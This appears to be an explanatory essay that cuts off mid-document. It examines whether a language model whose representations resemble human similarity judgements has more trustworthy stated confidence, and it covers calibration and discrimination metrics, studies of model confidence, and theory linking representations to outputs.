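# Does human-like representation make an AI model's stated certainty trustworthy?

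## The question and the ideas it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can say how certain they are of an answer. Suppose a nurse asks one whether two drugs are safe together, and it replies that they are, with 90 percent certainty. The company that sells the model says its engineers have found that the model organises concepts much as people do, with aspirin close to ibuprofen and both far from a bicycle. Should the nurse now trust the 90 percent more?

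The 90 percent is a claim about how often answers like this one turn out right, while the company's background concerns which things the model treats as alike. That likeness to human thinking can seem a reason to trust the model's certainty, because a colleague who sees a field the way you do is easier to follow, and when they sound sure you have some idea why. But getting from likeness to accuracy requires an argument, and testing that argument requires ideas about comparing minds and checking probabilities.

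### Representations and how to compare them

When a model processes an input, such as a word or a photograph, each unit in its network has some level of activity. Researchers can record those levels as a list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the input. Brains have representations in the same sense, though nobody can measure most of them directly. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the idea.

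Suppose a model represents a dog as (4, 3), a wolf as (3, 4) and a sofa as (5, 0). A common measure of the similarity of two lists is their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their geometric lengths. All three lists have length 5, so dog and wolf score (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96, dog and sofa 20/25 = 0.80, and wolf and sofa 15/25 = 0.60. The table of these scores for every pair is the model's similarity matrix.

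The raw numbers mean nothing outside that one model. Swap the two entries in every list, so that the dog becomes (3, 4) and the sofa (0, 5), and all three similarities stay exactly where they were. This is why researchers compare matrices and leave the lists alone. A brain and a network share no units, but each yields some similarity between a dog and a wolf. For people, psychologists usually build the matrix from behaviour, by collecting similarity ratings or by asking which of three items is the odd one out. Here are some invented human ratings beside the model above (A) and another invented model (B), which represents the wolf as (0, 5):

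| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| dog, sofa | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| wolf, sofa | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Model B puts the dog nearer to the sofa than to the wolf, as a system might if it grouped things by where they turn up in photographs. Model A has the same ordering as people and correlates with them at 0.94. (That 0.94 forgives a lot. Model A has dog and sofa at 0.80 where people have 0.30, and a correlation looks only at the pattern.)

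Such a score measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, here a model and people, internally treat the same items as similar or different. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) set out a common framework for cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and deliberately leave the formula open. Researchers choose the items, the part of the network to read, and the function that reduces two sets of representations to one number, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same two systems. For example, shape and texture mostly go together in natural photographs, so a system that relies on texture can look well aligned on those items with people who rely on shape. Saying that a model "organises concepts much as people do" therefore always refers to a score on some set of items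 under some measure.

### What counts as a model's confidence

A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability it gives to the text of its answer is its token probability, which often serves as a measure of confidence. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this measure is flawed because many different strings can express the same answer, which divides the probability among them, and because training on human feedback skews the probabilities. Commercial providers also often withhold these probabilities from users.

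Users see stated confidence, the certainty expressed in a model's output. It may be a number ("90 percent") or a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"), which doesn't correspond to a fixed number. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all of these on multiple-choice questions.

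A probe is a simple predictor trained to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. To build one for confidence, researchers record the model's activity on many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, fit a weighted sum of the activity values to predict the mark, and test it on questions not used in the fitting. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this at evenly spaced layers and compares the results with the same models' stated confidence.

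These measures can differ within a single model. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which researchers tell a model that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Asked for the chance of heads, the model correctly gives 70 percent. Asked to produce flips, it picks heads and tails with token probabilities that do not match that figure. So when someone reports that a model is 90 percent sure, it matters which measure they mean, and the nurse has only the stated number.

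### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: answers given at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

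ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N the total, acc_b the share right and conf_b the mean confidence.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with a stated certainty of 90 percent and 100 with 60 percent. It gets 70 of the first group right and 60 of the second. The gaps between certainty and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10. All of the error comes from the answers given at 90 percent, which are the ones a user is most likely to act on without checking.

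Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. Researchers usually report it as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. The model above has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has 90 percent confidence and the wrong one 60 percent in 2,800 of these pairs, and the two tie in 4,500. Counting each tie as half gives 5,050 out of 9,100, or 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

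We could fix the model's calibration by having it state 65 percent confidence in every answer. It answered 130 of 200 questions correctly, which is 65 percent, so its ECE would drop to zero. But its AUROC would drop to 0.5, meaning that its confidence would be useless for spotting mistakes even though it was perfectly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant 60 percent in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason.

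Real models are less extreme, but they have a milder form of the same problem. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on a quarter of its answers and has an AUROC of 0.71. If its operator withheld the least confident answers until errors fell to 5 percent, 52 percent of the correct answers would be withheld too. The loss is still about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

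The same split appears in measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for agreement among repeated answers, with no statistically detectable difference between the best and the worst. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that the ECEs alone don't show. Resolution measures how far a signal sorts answers into more and less accurate groups. The questions differed somewhat from signal to signal, so the comparison is rough.

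### How well current models do

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model carried out tasks with software tools and then rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, Claude models most of all. Discrimination improved on simulated customer service, but on GAIA, a set of open-ended research and file-handling tasks, it did not improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Recent models were therefore better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at picking out the tasks they would fail.

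On short questions, the best models already do about as well as one human volunteer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and graded them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent certainty each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The Brier score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so 0.103 is a good overall score but weak evidence about any one of the three.

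How far a stated confidence can be trusted also depends on which model states it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts, with 102 scored answers each. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 percent, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent. Claude Fable 5 was right as often as GPT-5.6-sol, but its stated confidence averaged only 89 percent. A user who had learned what "98 percent" means from GPT-5.6-sol would have overestimated Gemini's accuracy by 13 points.

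Hard problems are where things really go wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, put a probability on each, and then try. After an audit, 87 problems remained:

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
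|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

By the model's own estimates, it should have solved about 54 problems. It solved 9, which is remarkable as mathematics, but the estimates were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513. They were better at ranking the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher estimate than an unsolved one. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but it would be a mistake to read any of them as a probability. However, the model chose the problems, and keeping only those with high estimates tends to select overestimates.

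An AUROC above 0.7 is fairly typical, but it isn't guaranteed. Yona and colleagues found values of 0.70 to 0.85 across earlier studies of factual questions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79 after solving. For factual recall the gain was modest. On one narrow task, guessing an author's age from a piece of writing, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six leading models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on the wrong answers. For some of those models, a reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have been checking the ones more likely to be right.

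### The argument under test

None of these studies asked whether the models organise concepts as people do. Someone who thinks that this matters for trust needs an argument along these lines:

1. The model's representations match people's.
2. So its confidence rests on considerations similar to a person's.
3. So people can understand its confidence.
4. So they can rely on it.

Others have made parts of this argument much more carefully. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe how Google DeepMind retrained vision models on human-like similarity judgements, which they call "a step towards building more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". They also report that the retrained models acquired a form of "human-like" uncertainty, which rose and fell with the time people took to decide. These claims cover the first step of the argument and part of the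 second, for models that handle images. They measured reliability mostly as accuracy, for instance when the type of image changed, and do not claim that a model's stated certainty becomes more believable.

Muttenthaler and colleagues are more favourable to some parts of the four-step chain than to others. They describe much of the work on interpreting networks as trying to connect a network's representations to simpler spaces that people can understand, which is roughly the hope behind step 3. They also think that human-like representations might help give models human values. But they write that representational alignment is "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs, nor will it guarantee them". The chain is a reconstruction, and neither group defends all of it.

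The chain can't be a proof. If we added a routine to model A from the table above that output "99 percent sure" after every answer, its similarity matrix would not change, so step 1 would be as true as before, but step 2 would be false. The argument therefore has to assume that whatever makes a model's representations human-like also tends to shape how it arrives at its confidence. That could well be true, but only evidence can settle it.

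Step 3 also has a gap, because a model can share someone's considerations without conveying them, as when it states only "90 percent." Step 4 has the largest gap, because people's own considerations often mislead them. Khaitan and colleagues remark that human mathematicians are also bad at judging which open problems they can solve, and spend years on some of them. A model that weighed a conjecture exactly as a mathematician does would share the mathematician's optimism.

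### Human-like, understandable, accurate

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each concern a different property of a model's confidence. Confidence is human-like if it is high where people's is high and low where theirs is low, understandable if a reader can tell from it how sure the model is, and accurate if it does well on calibration and discrimination. Confidence can have any one of these properties without the others, though people tend not to distinguish them when they talk about trustworthy AI.

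Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. People also have a well-documented preference for 7, so the model's probabilities are human-like here. They are also badly wrong, because a fair draw gives 7 only 10 percent of the time. A user who asks once sees a single 7 and can't tell how likely the model was to give that answer.

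Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, gave its confidence as percentages that anyone can read. Nearly all were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100. Its Brier score was 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing and admitting it. The model was markedly overconfident, unlike the volunteer, whose confidence was well judged.

The information a probe picks up can be accurate without having the other two properties. It can be well calibrated even when it is scattered over thousands of activity values in which no person could see any doubt. Fitting the probe requires only a record of which answers were right, not human judgements of similarity or certainty, and the result need not be low on the questions that people find hard. If the nurse could have only one of the three properties, accuracy would be the one to ask for, though someone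 would still have to turn the information into a number.

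## What theory says about shared representations and confidence

Suppose the company in the nurse's case is right and its model's representations match people's very closely. We could then infer something about the model's confidence, but much less than the nurse would need.

### What a perfect match guarantees

The most favourable result comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Let X be an input, such as a photograph or a question, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be two systems' representations of it. Almudévar and Ortega call these representationally similar if each contains everything about X that the other does:

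I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X for an observer who already has Z₁. Replacing X with a task Y, such as naming the animal in the photograph, turns the same equation into a definition of functional similarity on that task. Representational similarity is therefore functional similarity on one extremely demanding task, reconstructing the input.

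Representationally similar systems are provably functionally similar on every task whose answer the input determines. This is because if a representation Z₂ adds no information about the input X beyond what Z₁ contains, it also adds none about any quantity that depends only on X. The converse is false, because two networks can name animals equally well even if only one represents the background.

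This applies to confidence because predicting whether the model will answer a question correctly can be one of those tasks. It is one if the question determines both the correct answer and the model's answer. So if a model and a pharmacist had representationally similar states when reading questions about drugs, an ideal probe fitted to the pharmacist's states would flag the model's mistakes just as accurately as one fitted to the model's own states.

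However, this definition ignores how a system organises its information. It makes a text representationally similar to an encrypted copy of itself, since each determines the other, and nobody would call the encrypted copy human-like. Almudévar and Ortega deal with this by limiting the observer. They choose a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, and define usable information as

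I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest it can reach with Z. If V contains only simple linear predictors, the encrypted text is close to useless. The guarantee survives, provided that V is closed under composition (doing one permitted operation after another is itself permitted) and that the same input always produces the same representation. Widening V can only raise the similarity, so two systems may match for a powerful observer and not for a weak one.

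Almudévar and Ortega also tested the idea on 58 trained image models, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they trained a "stitcher", which converts one network's activity into a form that the other network's final layers can use, and checked whether the combined network kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance of passing this check, though many pairs with low similarity also passed. In the simplest networks, the usual comparison of similarity matrices closely tracked their measure (R² = 0.91), so the result is somewhat relevant to the scores researchers normally report. But they measured accuracy, not confidence, and they didn't test people or transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

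Two systems can also score high on similarity without matching perfectly, and confidence can be among the things that differ. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that two popular measures, CKA (centred kernel alignment) and CCA (canonical correlation analysis), capture the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two systems across a wide range of possible tasks. That average can be high even if the readouts don't agree at all on one task. Suppose two networks each spread their activity evenly over ten uncorrelated signals. They share nine, and the tenth in each is unrelated to anything in the other. Their linear CKA is 0.9. If one network's tenth signal is its confidence, a linear readout can recover it from that network but not at all from the other.

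Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that similarity measures generally give more weight to large differences in activity, but a system may rely heavily on a signal that hardly varies. If confidence is such a signal, two systems could differ completely on it and still have a similarity score close to 1.

### The same confidence from a different representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to solve exactly. In a two-layer linear network, a matrix W₁ turns the input x into a representation h = W₁x, and a matrix W₂ turns h into the output W₂h. Now take any invertible matrix G and insert G and its inverse between the layers, so that W₁ becomes GW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂G⁻¹. The output is

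W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is what it was before. The representation, though, has changed from h to Gh.

Model A from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Let its lists for the dog, the wolf and the sofa be the inputs, and let W₁ be the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. Let W₂ be (0, 1), so the second entry is the score for "this is an animal". Let G have rows (4, −3) and (−3, 4). Its inverse has rows (4/7, 3/7) and (3/7, 4/7), so the new readout W₂G⁻¹ is (3/7, 4/7).

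| Item | Representation before | Representation after | Score, before and after | Confidence that it is an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 3) | (7, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| wolf | (3, 4) | (0, 7) | 4 | 98% |
| sofa | (5, 0) | (20, −15) | 0 | 50% |

The last column puts the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Every output is the same as before, but the cosine of dog and wolf has dropped from 0.96 to 0, and that of wolf and sofa from 0.60 to −0.60, while dog and sofa stay at 0.80. The correlation with the invented human ratings falls from 0.94 to 0.16. Because the two networks have the same confidence in every answer, they have the same calibration and discrimination, even though the first looks very human-like and the second hardly does.

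Braun and colleagues demonstrated the extent of this freedom by finding weights for a linear network that arranged its representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still did its task perfectly. They then reshaped the hidden activity of a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits, so that its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any training image.

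Braun and colleagues show that in linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forces a network into any particular similarity matrix. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because the solutions that best withstand it all have the same matrix, which the training data determine. Ordinary training may well favour solutions of this kind, and perhaps brains face a similar pressure. If so, a match between a model and people is some evidence that both have learned the same task in a robust way. That is a good reason to take alignment scores seriously, but the task is usually something like recognising objects, which is different from judging one's own reliability.

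Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, extend the analysis to a class of models that includes language models. These compute the probability of a next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the model's final representation of the text, g(y) is a list of numbers belonging to the token, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their lists are varied enough to span the whole space. Then their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map, which is to say by a G.

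Near-agreement between two models' probabilities guarantees much less than exact agreement. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose probabilities are as close as one likes, yet no linear map relates their representations. They do this by scaling up the lists g(y), which pushes both models towards certainty in the same answers. So even if a model were almost exactly as sure as another system about everything, we couldn't infer that they organise concepts in the same way.

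### A different confidence from the same representation

The converse is easier to show. Suppose a model reads the nurse's question, and its representation produces logits (raw scores) of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe". To get probabilities, a language model divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, and normalises:

p(safe) = e^(3/T) / (e^(3/T) + e^(1/T))

With T = 1 this gives 88 percent, and with T = 3 it gives 66 percent. The representation and the answer are the same in both cases, and only the readout differs. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the temperature is an outside setting that the user chooses. If answers like this one are right about two times in three, the readout at T = 3 is well calibrated and the one at T = 1 is overconfident by about 22 points. The nurse could not find out which readout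 produced the number on the screen by comparing representations.

Changing the temperature does not reduce discrimination on two-way questions like this one, because it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. Other changes to the readout could reduce it. For instance, a readout that added confidence to every long answer would change the ranking without changing the representation.

The usual scores can stay the same even when the change happens inside the representation. If we divide every number in each list by 3 and keep the same linear readout, the logits fall to 1 and 1/3, exactly as if T were 3. Cosines depend only on direction, so the similarity matrix doesn't change. Harvey and colleagues note that CKA is also unaffected by overall scale.

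### Available information and used information

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, while Braun and colleagues report representational similarity without functional similarity. Both are right because they use "function" differently. Almudévar and Ortega use it for what an ideal readout could extract from a representation, and they state that the outputs of actual readouts need not agree. Braun and colleagues use it for what the network outputs. In the temperature example, the two copies of the model have identical representations, so an ideal readout would do equally well from either, but the actual readouts are 22 points apart.

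The example with G fits too. G has an inverse, so it destroys no information. The two hidden layers therefore match perfectly for an observer who can apply any linear map, but not for one who can only rotate and rescale.

A match therefore concerns the information available in a model, whereas the model's confidence depends on the information it uses. Harvey and colleagues give a reason to expect some connection between the two, since the next layer can easily access anything a linear readout can recover from the layer before it. But the next layer may still ignore that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. One is use, which means the state has to guide what the model does. The state also has to be accurate, coherent (so that rewording a sentence makes no difference)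 and uniform across subjects.

Herrmann and Levinstein have good reason to ask for more than accuracy. In earlier work, they examined probes that predicted from a model's activity whether a sentence was true. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". This showed that the probes weren't detecting truth in general. Researchers have also found separate internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in language models, which is evidence that a model can contain information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when stating its confidence.

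Muttenthaler and colleagues deny that aligned representations guarantee aligned outputs, but they describe the two as tightly coupled. A system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output, and learning those outputs reshapes its representations. This is probably the best reason to expect human-like representations and human-like confidence to go together in real models, whose weights come from training rather than from someone's choice of G. But whether they do depends on what the training rewards. One developer might reward a model for confidence that matches its record, and another might reward it for sounding sure. Both could start from the same human-like representations, but the nurse would be much better off with the first developer's model.

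### Does the model have a confidence to match?

Step 2 of the argument, that the model's confidence rests on considerations similar to a person's, seems to assume that the model has confidence in the sense that people do. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models:

- **Meaning.** When researchers attribute credences to language models, they generally mean it literally. Many of them want models that are honest about how sure they are, and they distinguish this from a model that merely imitates a well-calibrated person.
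- **Existence.** It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, which shows that the information is there. They could do so just as well if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.
- **Measurement.** Even if language models have credences, the current methods of measuring them may not track them.

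The sceptical worry about measurement bears most directly on the nurse. A model's stated confidence is one draw from a random process, and another draw might have given a different number. Asking many times and counting the answers helps, but the counts depend on the sampling temperature and on which tokens the user allows. Keeling and Street think that neutral settings (T = 1, with no tokens excluded) would remove this distortion, but they argue that we would still lack an explanation of why the counts should reflect a credence.

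A different problem with token probabilities is that they attach to pieces of text, not propositions. If a model gives 70 percent to "Yes" and 12 percent to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. Rewording the question can also change both numbers.

Representational similarity might help a little in showing that a model has credences. Credences would explain the model's abilities somewhat better if its internal states were organised like ours than if they had nothing in common with ours. But a similarity matrix for dogs, wolves and sofas compares concepts, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Similarity doesn't help at all with measuring credences. Temperature and sampling act after the representation, so the matrix would look the same however badly they distorted the answer. Keeling and Street ask for a mechanism that connects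 an internal state to the output, and only work on that connection could supply one.

The nurse may reasonably not care whether the model has credences. Keeling and Street grant that if we only want calibrated probabilities, it doesn't matter whether they reflect credences. So their scepticism is a problem for step 2, but someone could still argue for step 4 without relying on step 2.

### Trusting the reasoning or trusting the record

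In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe that other route. They define trusting an AI model as accepting some risk in the belief that it will keep to a particular contract, which they insist on making explicit. For the nurse, the contract would be that the model's stated confidence is calibrated.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes two sources of trust in a model. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, when the user understands how the model reached its decision and this fits the user's prior idea of how one should reach it. A doctor who cites respectable studies earns trust in this way. Extrinsic trust comes from tested behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

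Representational similarity is a weak basis for intrinsic trust. An alignment score doesn't show the nurse how the model reached this answer about these two drugs. The nurse also judges reasoning by how it handles doses and interactions, and hardly by whether it treats aspirin as closer to ibuprofen than to a bicycle. Similarity is more useful for finding faults. A competent system should represent two brand names for the same drug almost alike, so if a model represents them very differently, the nurse has some reason to doubt its confidence about either.

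Extrinsic trust doesn't require looking inside the model, but the test questions have to resemble those the user will ask. A model with an excellent record on exam questions might still be overconfident about a rare combination of drugs.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose testing whether trust is warranted by changing the model's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether the trust changes too. In their example, a user trusts a model's predictions because its interface is polished. Polish and accuracy may well go together, since both cost money. But if someone made the predictions worse, the interface would look the same and the user would still trust the model, so the trust is unwarranted.

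Trust based on a similarity score fails the same check. If the temperature in the drug example is lowered from 3 to 1, the model's confidence rises from 66 to 88 percent and it is no longer calibrated, but the score does not change. Trust based on the score is therefore unwarranted for the nurse's contract, even if the model happens to be well calibrated. Trust based on calibration tests passes the check because repeating the tests would reveal the change.

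A model's predictions depend on its representations and not on its interface, so one might object that the comparison is unfair. This difference could change the conclusion under a different contract. If the contract were that the model won't mistake a wolf for a sofa, damage to the representations might both break the contract and lower the score. Trust based on the score could then be warranted.

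### What the argument would need

To make the four-step argument valid, someone would have to add a premise at each step:

- **From 1 to 2:** the match covers whatever in the representation carries the model's confidence, including its scale, and the model's readout uses it roughly as people use theirs.
- **From 2 to 3:** the number or phrase that the model outputs conveys this confidence, and readers interpret it correctly.
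- **From 3 to 4:** on questions of the relevant kind, confidence formed in this way is calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones.

With these additions the conclusion follows, but the last premise does most of the work. If tests show that a model's stated confidence is calibrated and discriminates well on questions like the nurse's, the nurse can rely on it without knowing anything about the model's representations. (Someone who wants to combine the model's confidence with their own needs a further condition, confidence alignment, on how the two together relate to outcomes.)

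Nobody can test a model on every kind of question, and shared representations could still matter for the untested ones. If a model organises concepts as people do, confidence that is calibrated on familiar questions may be more likely to stay calibrated on unfamiliar ones. A high alignment score would then give the nurse a reason to extend some trust beyond the tested cases. None of these theorems implies or rules out this effect. Whether it happens is a question about trained models, and the answer depends partly on how closely they match people.

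## How closely model representations match human similarity judgements

Much of the evidence on how closely models match people comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed online participants three of these photographs at a time and had them pick the one least like the other two. Unlike ratings, this odd-one-out task doesn't require participants to put a number on how alike two things seem, or to agree on what "7 out of 10 similar" means. The dataset has grown to about 4.7 million choices.

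### From similarities to choices

A model can do the task without being trained on it. Researchers run the three images through the model, compute the similarity of each pair of representations, and set aside the most similar pair. The remaining image is the model's odd one out. Model A from the earlier example represents the dog and the wolf as the most similar pair, so its odd one out would be the sofa.

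People don't all choose alike, so researchers usually turn the similarities into probabilities. For three images a, b and c, the probability that a is the odd one out is

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where S_bc is the similarity of the two images left over if a goes, and T is a temperature like the one that language models use. Here are model A's probabilities at two temperatures:

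| Odd one out | Pair left over | Similarity | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | dog, wolf | 0.96 | 39% | 81% |
| wolf | dog, sofa | 0.80 | 33% | 16% |
| dog | wolf, sofa | 0.60 | 27% | 2% |

The usual score is odd-one-out accuracy, the share of triplets on which the model's top choice matches the person's. It is the same at both temperatures because the sofa is the model's top choice at both.

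### The noise ceiling

Some triplets are harder than others. Nearly everyone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra will remove the candelabra, but people disagree about which object to remove from a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 20 out of 30 people make the same choice, a model that gives one answer per triplet can match at most 20 of them.

To estimate the noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach, Hebart's team had many people judge the same 1,000 triplets. Comparing each person's answer with the majority answer among the others gives a match rate of 67.8 percent. A slightly different estimate from the same project gives 67.2 percent. Guessing gives 33.3 percent, so a model that scores 60 percent has covered almost four-fifths of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

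### Correlating similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without using choices. Researchers list the similarity of every pair of items for each system, then correlate the two lists. This is how models A and B got their correlations of 0.94 and 0.50 with people. Those lists had only three pairs each, but a set of 118 images has 6,903.

Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. With this measure, model A would score a perfect 1 and model B would stay at 0.50.

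RSA also works when a company keeps a model's internal activity private. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate how related the words were in every pair from a list of 67, and compared the results with the ratings of eight people. GPT-4o came closest to the human average, but it matched any individual person only moderately, and none of the models reproduced the way people differ from one another. By most of these scores, a "human-like" model is one that resembles an average person, and the nurse may not be very close to the average.

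### Larger image models were not closer to people

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared dozens of image models with people on the THINGS choices. The models ranged from small early networks to a very large one trained on about three billion images, which matched people's choices 53.9 percent of the time without any adjustment. That is around 60 percent of the way from guessing to the ceiling, so the first step of the argument was partly true of this model.

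Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was only weakly related to how closely models matched people. Its correlation with odd-one-out accuracy was 0.10. Size didn't help either. The small version of one design scored 40.3 percent on the odd-one-out task, and the large version, trained on the same images, scored 37.0 percent.

The training objective, the quantity a model is trained to minimise or maximise, did matter. Two ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.6 and 77.9 percent), but one matched people on 45.8 percent of triplets and the other on 52.8 percent. Different architectures trained with the same objective matched people about equally often.

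A likely explanation is that training on labels teaches a network to tell categories apart but does little to determine how it arranges them. Once a network can name dogs, wolves and sofas correctly, moving the dog closer to the wolf barely improves its training performance. Muttenthaler and colleagues found support for this when they made new triplets from category labels, with two images from one broad category and an odd one out from another. ImageNet accuracy was a good predictor of how well networks picked the odd one out in these triplets (r = 0.70).

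The findings about size and objective also held on two smaller sets of images, where people had judged similarity by arranging pictures on a screen. But agreement varied a lot by subject. Models represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. A model with a good overall score can therefore still be a bad match in the area a user cares about.

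### Fitting a linear map

The match improves a great deal if researchers may adjust the representations first. They learn a matrix W, multiply each image's representation x by it, and compute similarities from the results:

S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

W is a linear map fitted to make the observed human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. It is then tested on triplets of objects that were not used in the fitting.

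With a map, one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, rose from 46.7 to 60.6 percent. The best models all scored between 60 and 61.5 percent after mapping. A statistical model built directly from the human choices reached about 64 percent, but it can't handle new images. Maps learned on THINGS also improved the match on the two smaller image sets, so they had captured something general about how people judge similarity.

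This is evidence that image models contain much of the information people use to judge similarity. But the map is applied outside the model, so the network still runs on its original representations, and its answers and confidence don't change. CLIP's 14-point gain therefore reflects information that is available in the model but that the model doesn't necessarily use.

The models trained on images and text had similar scores even though their datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

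### Agreement on ratings and on structure in language

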